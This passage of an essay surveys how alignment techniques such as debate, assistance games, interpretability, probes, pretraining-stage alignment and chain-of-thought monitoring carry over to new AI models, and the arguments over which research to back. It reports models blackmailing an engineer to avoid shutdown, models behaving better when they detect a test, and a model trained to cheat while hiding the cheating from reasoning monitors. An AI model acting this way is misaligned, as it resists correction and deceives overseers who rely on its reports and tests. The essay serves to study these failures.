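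This dismissal was premature, and the same review lists an active project it calls "debate 2.0". In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had human experts debate questions about stories the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser who might be lying. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate still beat a single adviser, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was clear mainly when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not.

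This limit is important because hiding a text from the judge creates a gap in information, whereas the original proposal was for judges less intelligent than the debaters. A judge can verify a quotation from a hidden story, but a difficult piece of reasoning may contain nothing comparable to verify.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists five works with "debate" in their titles in a single section. One of them proposes "prover-estimator" debate, a new design meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. Debate has thus returned to research, once models could argue well enough to test it. It addresses the same problem, relies on the same principle and keeps much of the original procedure. It has not fully returned, because developers have not made it a standard part of training.

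### Assistance games and value learning

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, took a more theoretical approach. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game. A person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does.

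A robot that is uncertain about the reward can have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it assigns a planned action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and the person switches it off only when the action is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so waiting is best.

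The result depends on the person being right often enough. If the person chooses correctly with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 4, which is less than 2 when p is below 0.6. A robot that estimates p to be below 0.6 would therefore act without waiting. A robot that is certain of the reward gains nothing by waiting, even if it is mistaken. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that robots of this kind can resist correction if their designers give them a faulty model of what people might want.

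Amodei and colleagues mentioned assistance games in 2016 as a way to avoid side effects, but correctly thought practical systems were a long way off. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game *Minecraft*, where it had to infer the plan from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to take. This was a large advance over earlier assistance games, but *Minecraft* is still much simpler than an office.

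Researchers have mostly abandoned the broader ambition. The 2023 review puts "ambitious value learning" and "provably beneficial" AI in its graveyard. It lists reward learning as active and describes RLHF as one of the "industrialised" forms of reward learning. A Berkeley researcher's *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) similarly groups RLHF with inverse reinforcement learning and constitutional AI under value learning.

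By that description, value learning succeeded, but RLHF leaves out the feature that made assistance games attractive. The robot in an assistance game stays uncertain about what the person wants and keeps learning from them while it works, whereas RLHF usually trains a reward model and then treats its scores as correct. RLHF therefore addresses the same problem but keeps only half of the principle. A small research programme still works on the full procedure and accounts for five works in the 2025 review.

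### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned by studying its internal activity. In 2020 Olah's team at OpenAI published detailed studies of a network that classified photographs. They traced "circuits", groups of units connected by weights that people can understand. For example, one unit detected cars by combining signals from a unit that detected windows in the upper part of its view and a unit that detected wheels in the lower part.

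Olah and several colleagues then moved to Anthropic and started again with transformers. In late 2021 they worked out how very small transformers with only attention layers operate. They discovered "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The principle of tracing circuits carried over from image models, but the procedure needed new mathematics for attention.

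In larger language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The likely reason is that the network stores more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Sparse autoencoders try to recover these directions. If x is the network's activity, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength, training minimises

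‖x − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|,

where λ sets the price of using features. Suppose the activity is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions reproduce it with strengths 3 and 4, at a cost of 7λ. The third direction alone reproduces it with strength 5, at a cost of 5λ. The penalty therefore favours the explanation with one feature.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field had used the same idea in 1996 to explain vision. They looked for a set of elements that could reproduce small patches of natural photographs using only a few at a time, and got edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. For each patch, their program had to search for the best strength for each element. A sparse autoencoder, which puts the idea to a different use, is faster because it computes the strengths in one step.

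In 2023, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. A year later, it extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened the feature that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. Sparse autoencoders quickly became popular, even though nobody had shown that they were the best tool for any particular safety task.

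In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after linear probes did better at detecting harmful requests. Probes date from 2016, so this was a return to an older technique, with the procedure unchanged. Neel Nanda and colleagues later set out a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem and use the simplest tool that works. In January 2026 János Kramár and colleagues described how DeepMind adapted probes to detect misuse of its publicly deployed Gemini models.

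Other researchers did not follow immediately. The 2025 review lists 44 works on sparse coding and 3 on pragmatic interpretability. Because papers take months to write and pragmatic interpretability was a new category, these counts reflect the previous year's enthusiasm more than what researchers would choose next.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are still trained by reconstruction, as autoencoders were in 2006, but they use English text in place of numbered features. One model turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Vague descriptions lead to poor reconstructions, so training favours informative ones. People can read the descriptions directly, without having to work out what each feature represents. But a description that helps the second model reconstruct the activity could still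 mislead a human reader.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both are examples of distributional shift, which was on the 2016 list and now affects the methods meant to make models safe.

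### Counting live and dead agendas

The shallow reviews are the closest thing alignment research has to a census. They group work into "agendas". *Methodology*, a page on the 2025 review's website, loosely defines an agenda by similar methods or aims, or a shared group of people. An agenda is therefore often broader than a technique.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
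| Main division | Understand models, control them, have AI solve the problem, theory | The same, plus safety by design | Methods that look inside a model and methods that do not |
| Listed as inactive | About 17 entries, mostly ideas | Mostly teams and people | Half of a Meta laboratory, and "Science of Evals" |

These figures can't establish a rate of abandonment. More than half of the 2023 graveyard's entries come with a successor or a note that the idea is still being pursued, so the number of abandoned ideas roughly halves if renamed ones don't count. The 2024 list includes the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which closed, though some of its members continued their work elsewhere.

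The growth in links from 300 to 800 is also misleading. Arb Research estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have brought the total to only 360. Most of the increase must have come from searching harder, as they partly acknowledge. Names can also change for social reasons. In 2024, the reviewers replaced "prosaic alignment", the 2023 term for RLHF and similar methods, with "iterative alignment" because they wanted a name that the people doing the work would accept.

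RLHF, debate and the study of what individual units detect all existed by 2018 and were still active agendas in 2023. None of these descriptions is vague, so Leech's 2023 claim that the live agendas had changed completely in five years, except when described in very vague terms, is too strong. The claim is closer to the truth for exact procedures.

The reviews are more useful for following single cases. In 2023 externalised reasoning oversight was an active agenda at Anthropic. It aimed to make models reason in readable English, and to penalise dangerous-looking reasoning or discard the models that produced it. The 2024 review lists no public output for the agenda that year. In 2025 the idea returned as "chain of thought monitoring", with 17 works.

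The bottleneck had changed because OpenAI's o1 and its successors routinely wrote out long chains of reasoning. The advice about training had also changed. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating can learn to cheat without writing about it. Arb Research accordingly note that monitoring works only if training pressure doesn't make the reasoning misleading. The problem and the principle returned within about a year, without the penalty that had been part of the earlier procedure.

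All three reviews cover only public work, and the reviewers spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. The 2023 review warns that it probably contains more than ten inaccurate claims. More formal counts also have problems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) needed a corrected version because faults in its code had excluded relevant papers.

The 2025 review also contained invented entries. A commenter from AE Studio reported that all three titles listed as its work were invented, although the links led to real work with other titles. The one critique listed against the company was also invented, and its link was a placeholder. Arb Research had used language models to extract details from the links and format the results, which may have introduced the errors. These four entries made up the agenda's entire list. They would hardly affect the totals for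 800 entries, but the commenter had checked only that agenda.

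## Experiments on whether alignment techniques carry over to new models

Researchers can't test a method on models that don't exist yet, but they can change one thing about today's models, such as the architecture or the training data, and check whether the method still works. These experiments give evidence about whether a method will carry over to the next generation of models, which counts of research agendas don't measure. Simple tools for reading a network's activity have kept working fairly well after a change of architecture. Methods that rely on a model's behaviour or written reasoning depend much more on how developers trained the model.

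### Interpretability tools on recurrent models

Researchers developed most language-model interpretability tools on transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of these tools on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV.

The first tool, steering, adds a vector to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. If h is the activity at some layer, the vector is

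v = mean(h when the answer shows the behaviour) − mean(h when it does not).

The fairest comparison was between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. It had almost no effect on sycophancy in either model. These figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they overstate how well steering typically works in both models.

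The second tool, the tuned lens, uses a small linear map trained for each layer to predict the next token from that layer's activations. These predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

The third test is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice", then checked whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". They also tried to detect from the probes' outputs which name was in the prompt. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

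| Task and type of probe | Mamba | BTLM (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the correct answer, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Finding the correct answer, difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Detecting the "Bob" prompts, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Detecting the "Bob" prompts, difference of means | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The scores behind these averages differ widely between tasks. Mamba's logistic regression probe scored 0.97 at judging the sentiment of a text but 0.50 at squaring numbers. Mamba's own answers to the hard squaring questions scored 0.77 when the prompt contained "Alice", so the model contained information that the probe failed to detect.

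All three tools work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Mamba, RWKV and modern transformers all have one, which probably explains why the tools needed so little adjustment. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuit tracing, which for transformers usually means following attention from one token to another.

In 2024, Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso partly traced how a Mamba model predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found that one layer was a bottleneck and moved information about each name forward by one position. Junxuan Wang and colleagues found a similar shift the same year when they compared Mamba's induction circuits with a transformer's. The general approach of tracing circuits carried over to Mamba, but the procedure had to change, as it had when researchers moved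 from image models to transformers.

These experiments used small models. Paulo and colleagues also left out hybrids of recurrence and attention, the form in which recurrence has since returned.

### Training on reasons and training on test cases

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies in fictional situations where they could protect themselves or their goals by doing harm. Some, including Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop this and checked whether each one also improved behaviour elsewhere.

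The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this hardly helped. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. In the resulting examples, the assistant explained its ethical reasons more often. In another dataset, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem, and the assistant gave advice.

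| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows differed in a broader automated audit, although their results in the table look equally good. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on the audit's held-out measures, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on similar dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

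The comparison between advice and dilemmas changed both the situation and the quality of the responses, so it does not show that training data should be as unlike the test as possible. The advice dataset came from a better process, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without that rewriting, misalignment was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the quality of the reasons mattered a great deal.

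Making the training more varied also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to ordinary chat tasks used for reinforcement learning, scores on the blackmail-type tests improved faster, even though the tools were useless for those tasks. They think Claude 4's safety training included too little besides chat, so in other settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

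The experiments mostly used two sizes of Claude model, and the company that built the models also designed the tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Test results can also fail to carry over because a model detects that it is being tested. Nanda recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first seemed to show no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations because it had detected that they were tests. Anthropic measured the difference in the model's activity between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from the model's activity. This seems to have made the evaluations usable again. Paulo and colleagues tried the same kind of steering on Mamba.

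peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a similar problem with a newer model. Adding a line which said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line only reduced Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if they hold up, a behavioural test that was informative about one version of a model was much less so about the next.

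### Alignment during pretraining

Most alignment training happens after pretraining. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested whether starting it during pretraining would work better. They trained small language models, with about 124 million weights, to avoid offensive text, avoid revealing personal information or follow a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated each segment of the training text.

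Of the five methods they compared, conditional training worked best. It puts a label c, "good" or "bad", before each segment x and minimises

−Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | cᵢ, earlier text).

In conditional training, the model learns from all the text, with good and bad parts labelled, and users put the "good" label in front when they want it to write something. Removing the bad text would prevent the model from learning anything from it, including how to tell it apart from good text. Conditional training reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten with little loss of ability. It also did better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same feedback, even when fine-tuning took up half of the training. However, the three preferences tested are easy for a program to score, whereas honesty and good judgement are not.

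In 2025, Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights using a similar label for harmful text, along with filtering and rewritten web pages. The share of attacks that got a harmful answer fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This drop reflects the combined changes, so it does not isolate the label's effect.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on its own the same year. They removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then resisted learning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by later training could withstand. But they could still use the information if it was in the prompt. Filtering also deprives legitimate users of the knowledge. In 2026 Anthropic studied an alternative that confines such knowledge to separate modules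 of the network, which can be switched on or off.

In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained models of the same size on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it. Post-training shrank these differences but did not eliminate them.

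Kutasov and colleagues got a similar result with larger models by adding a stage between pretraining and chat training. In this stage they trained the models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, none of them about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Turning the documents into conversations made them less effective at teaching the constitution's contents.

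The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly easy test because Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that train a model to be harmless. Training on these tasks also improved the comparison model. Long training on difficult programming tasks, where cheating can be rewarded, would better test whether the effect lasts.

This work only partly repeats the earlier return of pretraining, because developers never widely used pretraining for alignment and then abandoned it. But the bottleneck is similar. Annotators could not label enough sentences to teach a network grammar, and developers cannot write an example for every situation in which an AI system might do harm. In both cases, the model relies on pretraining in situations that later examples don't cover.

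Erhan and colleagues predicted that the benefit of layerwise pretraining would last, but it did not last once labels were plentiful and networks were easier to train. Developers are now expanding reinforcement learning quickly, and it could similarly outweigh what a model learned from documents about good behaviour. Testing this would require varying the amount of later training over a wide range, as Paine and colleagues did with labelled photographs.

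### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025 after a test on harmful requests, including kinds that the training examples did not cover. They compared ordinary linear probes, which read the model's activity directly, with probes that received only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They hoped these features would correspond to the real concept and ignore accidental patterns.

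The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A probe with a single feature could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, and these too did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information that the probe needed.

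A result from one task may not hold for others, but Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in early 2025 with 113 datasets. They tested sparse autoencoders in conditions that should favour them, such as scarce, mislabelled or unbalanced examples. Sparse autoencoders sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve the results.

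Kenny Peng and colleagues replied later that year that these tests had measured the wrong thing. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can only find concepts that someone has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, agrees that they are "actually pretty great" for finding unexpected explanations but perform worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept is known in advance.

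Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders in this exploratory way. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that researchers look for active features in transcripts of worrying behaviour and can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. Interpreting the features is difficult because there are so many. If 50 are active at each token, a 500-token answer has 25,000 activations. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme therefore averaged the activity over each turn of conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages, which would leave 50 activations in this example.

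Anthropic compared the averaged features with the usual ones on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the usual ones, which often contained specific words from the text. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary and did not compare the features with linear probes, so the results do not contradict DeepMind's.

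Probes also have limits. When Kramár and colleagues adapted them for Gemini, existing designs trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones. And although the procedure for training probes has lasted a decade, each probe has to be retrained for a new model, because the same concept will generally have a different direction there.

### Written reasoning under training pressure

Reading a model's written reasoning requires no special tools, so this technique might work on any model that reasons in words. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitoring this reasoning is more effective than monitoring the model's actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. But it also warns that changes in training could make reasoning harder to monitor, and Google later found an example of this by accident.

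Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for cheating was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. The model used 61% fewer terms related to cheating in its reasoning by the end of the run, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

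These figures measure different things. Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start, and that the 26% rise refers to the number of cheats, giving 126 at the end. Cheats it never mentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, while cheats it mentioned at least once would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that reported every open mention would therefore have shown a 10% drop in cheating while unmentioned cheats quadrupled. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have been even more misleading.

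In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause, though two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. The result matches what Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found when they penalised such reasoning on purpose. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

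Avoiding the penalty may not be enough to keep a model's chain of thought monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes when it does reason in text. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects the reasoning of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

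draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without written reasoning. If so, the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 has made this kind of monitoring less reliable. Looped transformers, which run some layers more than once for each token, could add to the problem because they do more work before writing anything down.

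Developers can also miss such a change. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but nobody noticed when it was released because the benchmark that measures this did not exist yet.

Training might also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's answer. If Z is the reasoning and Y the answer to a given prompt, this is

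I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, and its reasoning always reveals which, the reasoning carries one bit of information about safety. If it reads the same either way, it carries none. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no direct reward for fooling one.

Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. Still, reasoning can predict an answer without revealing the motive behind it. A model could score well on this measure if it planned insecure code in detail but never mentioned that the weakness was deliberate.

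## Arguments about which alignment research to back

Transfer experiments can show whether a method still works after one change to today's models, but researchers also have to guess which changes are coming. Their advice on how to do this differs widely. Some look for ideas that would outlast any particular kind of AI system, while others work on existing systems and accept that much of the work may become obsolete.

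### Wentworth's case for general principles

In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth recommends looking for principles that are simple and general enough to survive a change of foundations. One such principle is that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For example, total momentum stays constant because the laws are the same everywhere in space. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved this principle in 1918. Her proof covered only classical physics and did not carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle did.

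Wentworth works on abstraction, which means discarding most of the information about something while still being able to answer questions about it. One result, the "Telephone Theorem", is that each part of any information that travels far enough is either completely lost or almost perfectly preserved. Wentworth expects some version of this to hold in any future theory, even if "information" and "distance" are redefined. On this view, trying to invent the future theory directly would be premature because there are too many candidates. General principles narrow the search, as those of classical physics did for quantum mechanics.

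The advice depends on Wentworth's forecast that the next paradigm in AI was less than five years away. He based this on the field's move from image classifiers to image generators to language models within the previous ten years. Chris Olah's team had just restarted from "roughly square zero" when it moved from image networks to transformers, and Wentworth expected the same to happen at the next shift.

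The best reply is that a field may not depend on any single foundation. In a later forum debate, one participant pointed out that people improve training data, attention, optimisers and hardware separately, and that most of these gains can be combined. A new kind of layer then replaces one part and leaves the others in place. The answer was that this describes fields that have already solved their central problem, and alignment has not.

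Lasting principles are also hard to recognise in advance. Wentworth suggests trusting one's instincts and looking for simplicity and generality. But Noether's theorem is famous partly because it survived, and a principle can be general enough to last yet too vague to help anyone decide what to build.

### How the forecast about circuits turned out

Wentworth's five years end in early 2027. Whether a new paradigm has arrived depends on the definition. Most leading models still rely on attention, but developers now train them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, let them reason at length and use them as agents. Wentworth counted the move from classifying images to generating them as a shift, and by that standard these changes probably count too.

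The forecast was too pessimistic about changes in architecture. Researchers have adapted circuit tracing to Mamba, and probes and steering needed little change. Christopher Potts points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads in transformers led to better state-space models, including H3 and BASED. Once researchers knew how transformers copy from earlier text, they could test whether state-space models did this well and redesign them. Potts was choosing successes to defend interpretability, but a circuit found in one architecture did help improve a rival one.

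Changes in how people use models have caused more trouble. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, reports that most existing techniques struggle with long chains of thought and with agents in complex environments. A circuit can explain how a model chooses one token, but a long answer contains thousands of tokens, and each one affects those that follow. Particular findings also failed to carry over to new kinds of model. For example, the car detector that Olah's team traced in an image network is of little use to someone studying a language model.

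Wentworth advised Olah to look, at a minimum, for tools that work on both image and text models. That advice has held up better than the forecast. Researchers first used linear probes on image classifiers, and the idea behind sparse autoencoders came from a study of photographs. Researchers still use both on language models.

### Christiano's case for the methods at hand

In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment research should focus on "prosaic" AI, meaning general AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano claimed only that the chance of this was above 10%, but argued that researchers could start at once because they already had the relevant learning algorithms, and that much of the work would probably apply to other kinds of AI too. Prosaic AI was also more likely if powerful AI came soon, when there would be less time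 to prepare. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was about ten times as important if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

Nobody knew the details of future systems, but Christiano put a limit on how much this ignorance could cost. Knowing the details in advance makes research more productive by a factor of at most

1 / (probability of the most likely possibility).

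Suppose a team works on the most likely design, which has a 25% chance of being the right one. Knowing the right design in advance would make the team's effort at most four times as valuable on average. Without that knowledge, though, the team might have nothing to show for its work in three cases out of four.

The evidence so far supports Christiano's position. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent and reinforcement learning. RLHF, which Christiano helped develop, carried over from video games to language models.

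A more serious objection is that a technique can fail as systems become more capable. Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, required solutions to work on systems much more capable than those of the time. They considered a technique unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or not thinking of a strategy. A behavioural test that works only while models don't recognise it has this flaw. Some models have since learned to recognise such tests without any change of paradigm.

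Daniel Filan raised a different doubt in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. When people were excited about AlphaGo, many expected general AI to resemble it, and Filan wondered whether they were now making the same mistake about language models. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be roughly an improved language model, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven would concentrate on language models regardless of how likely that outcome was, because nobody can study a system from a future paradigm.

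Later events only partly support Filan. Language models have changed a great deal since those interviews, but mostly by relying more on a method AlphaGo also used, in which a system first imitates people and then improves by reinforcement learning. If someone had studied in 2016 how AlphaGo's training could go wrong, some of that work would have been relevant again in 2024.

### Hendrycks and Woodside on following the methods that win

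In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside compared changes in machine learning to tsunamis. They wrote that language techniques from before BERT were almost entirely irrelevant, and that many vision techniques from before AlexNet had almost no influence. Vision researchers had spent years treating image recognition as applied mathematics, an attractive approach that did not work. In Hendrycks and Woodside's view, safety researchers cannot choose which methods win and have to work with the ones that do.

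Hendrycks and Woodside doubted that any algorithm a safety researcher developed in the late 2000s would still be useful. Datasets, trained people and a culture of taking safety seriously would have lasted better. They also suspected that large models were about to transform reinforcement learning, which would make safety methods designed for existing reinforcement learning a poor bet.

That forecast was fairly accurate. Language models transformed reinforcement learning, and most researchers dropped the penalties for side effects that they had tested in small game-like environments. But Hendrycks and Woodside were too pessimistic about old algorithms. Bengio's group had trained a neural network to predict the next word by 2003, and RLHF predicts people's preferences with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Datasets have proved less durable than Hendrycks and Woodside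 hoped, because a safety test loses much of its value once models recognise it.

The best reply to their advice is that researchers who always work on the leading technique start after developers have settled on a design. By then the design is hard to change, and a safer alternative is unlikely to be tried.

### Nanda's case for tests on present models

Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in two to five years. The researchers choose a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. They then look for a "proxy task", a measurable version of the goal on a current model. They limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm what they have found.

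This approach came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make the autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately. It was unclear what a somewhat better reconstruction was good for. He learned much more from trying the autoencoders on actual tasks.

The team's favourite example is Anthropic's use of steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested, which raised its measured misalignment rate from 0% to roughly 8%. The steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

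*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly on such a task by catching statements like "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives strategically without saying so.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the older goal of fully understanding networks. Gao argues that such understanding makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that describe the network more faithfully. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes the middle position that each side is right about something important but misses something else.

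Another critic objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, so a requirement to produce useful results within ten years would have ruled out their work. This comparison has survivorship bias, since most curiosity-driven projects produce no such theory. It is also little help to anyone who expects AGI within five years. The disagreement is mainly about how to divide people and money. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, "We need a portfolio of different things."

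### A bet with illustrative numbers

The disagreement depends on how likely current methods are to last. Suppose a technique that only works with current methods is worth 10 if those methods last and 0 if they don't, while a general principle is worth 4 either way. The technique is then worth more on average only if the chance that current methods last is above 40%.

The numbers are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If the general principle has only an even chance of leading to a usable method, it is worth 2 and the threshold falls to 20%. Work on the specific technique may also be worth less if many people already do it. If a thousand researchers are improving RLHF, one more may add much less than 10.

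The team does not have to give up the general approach completely. It could work on the specific technique and spend 0.5 on keeping the other one usable, for instance by maintaining the code and trying it on each new model. If current methods last, this spending gains nothing. If they don't, the team still has something worth 4. The average value is then

10p + 4(1 − p) − 0.5.

| Chance that current methods last | Specific technique only | General principle only | Specific technique, with the other kept usable |
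|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The upkeep is worthwhile when 4(1 − p) is more than 0.5, which means p is below 87.5%. The combination also beats the general principle alone unless p is below about 8%. This estimate is probably too favourable to upkeep, because a technique that nobody improves is unlikely to keep its full value. If the technique is worth only 2 when the team needs it, upkeep is worthwhile only when p is below 75%. If the team could rebuild the technique quickly from old papers, maintaining it would gain even less.

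Maintaining every dormant technique would soon become expensive. Maintenance makes the most sense for techniques that would be slow to rebuild and would work with several of the methods that might replace current ones.

### Less time for a method to return

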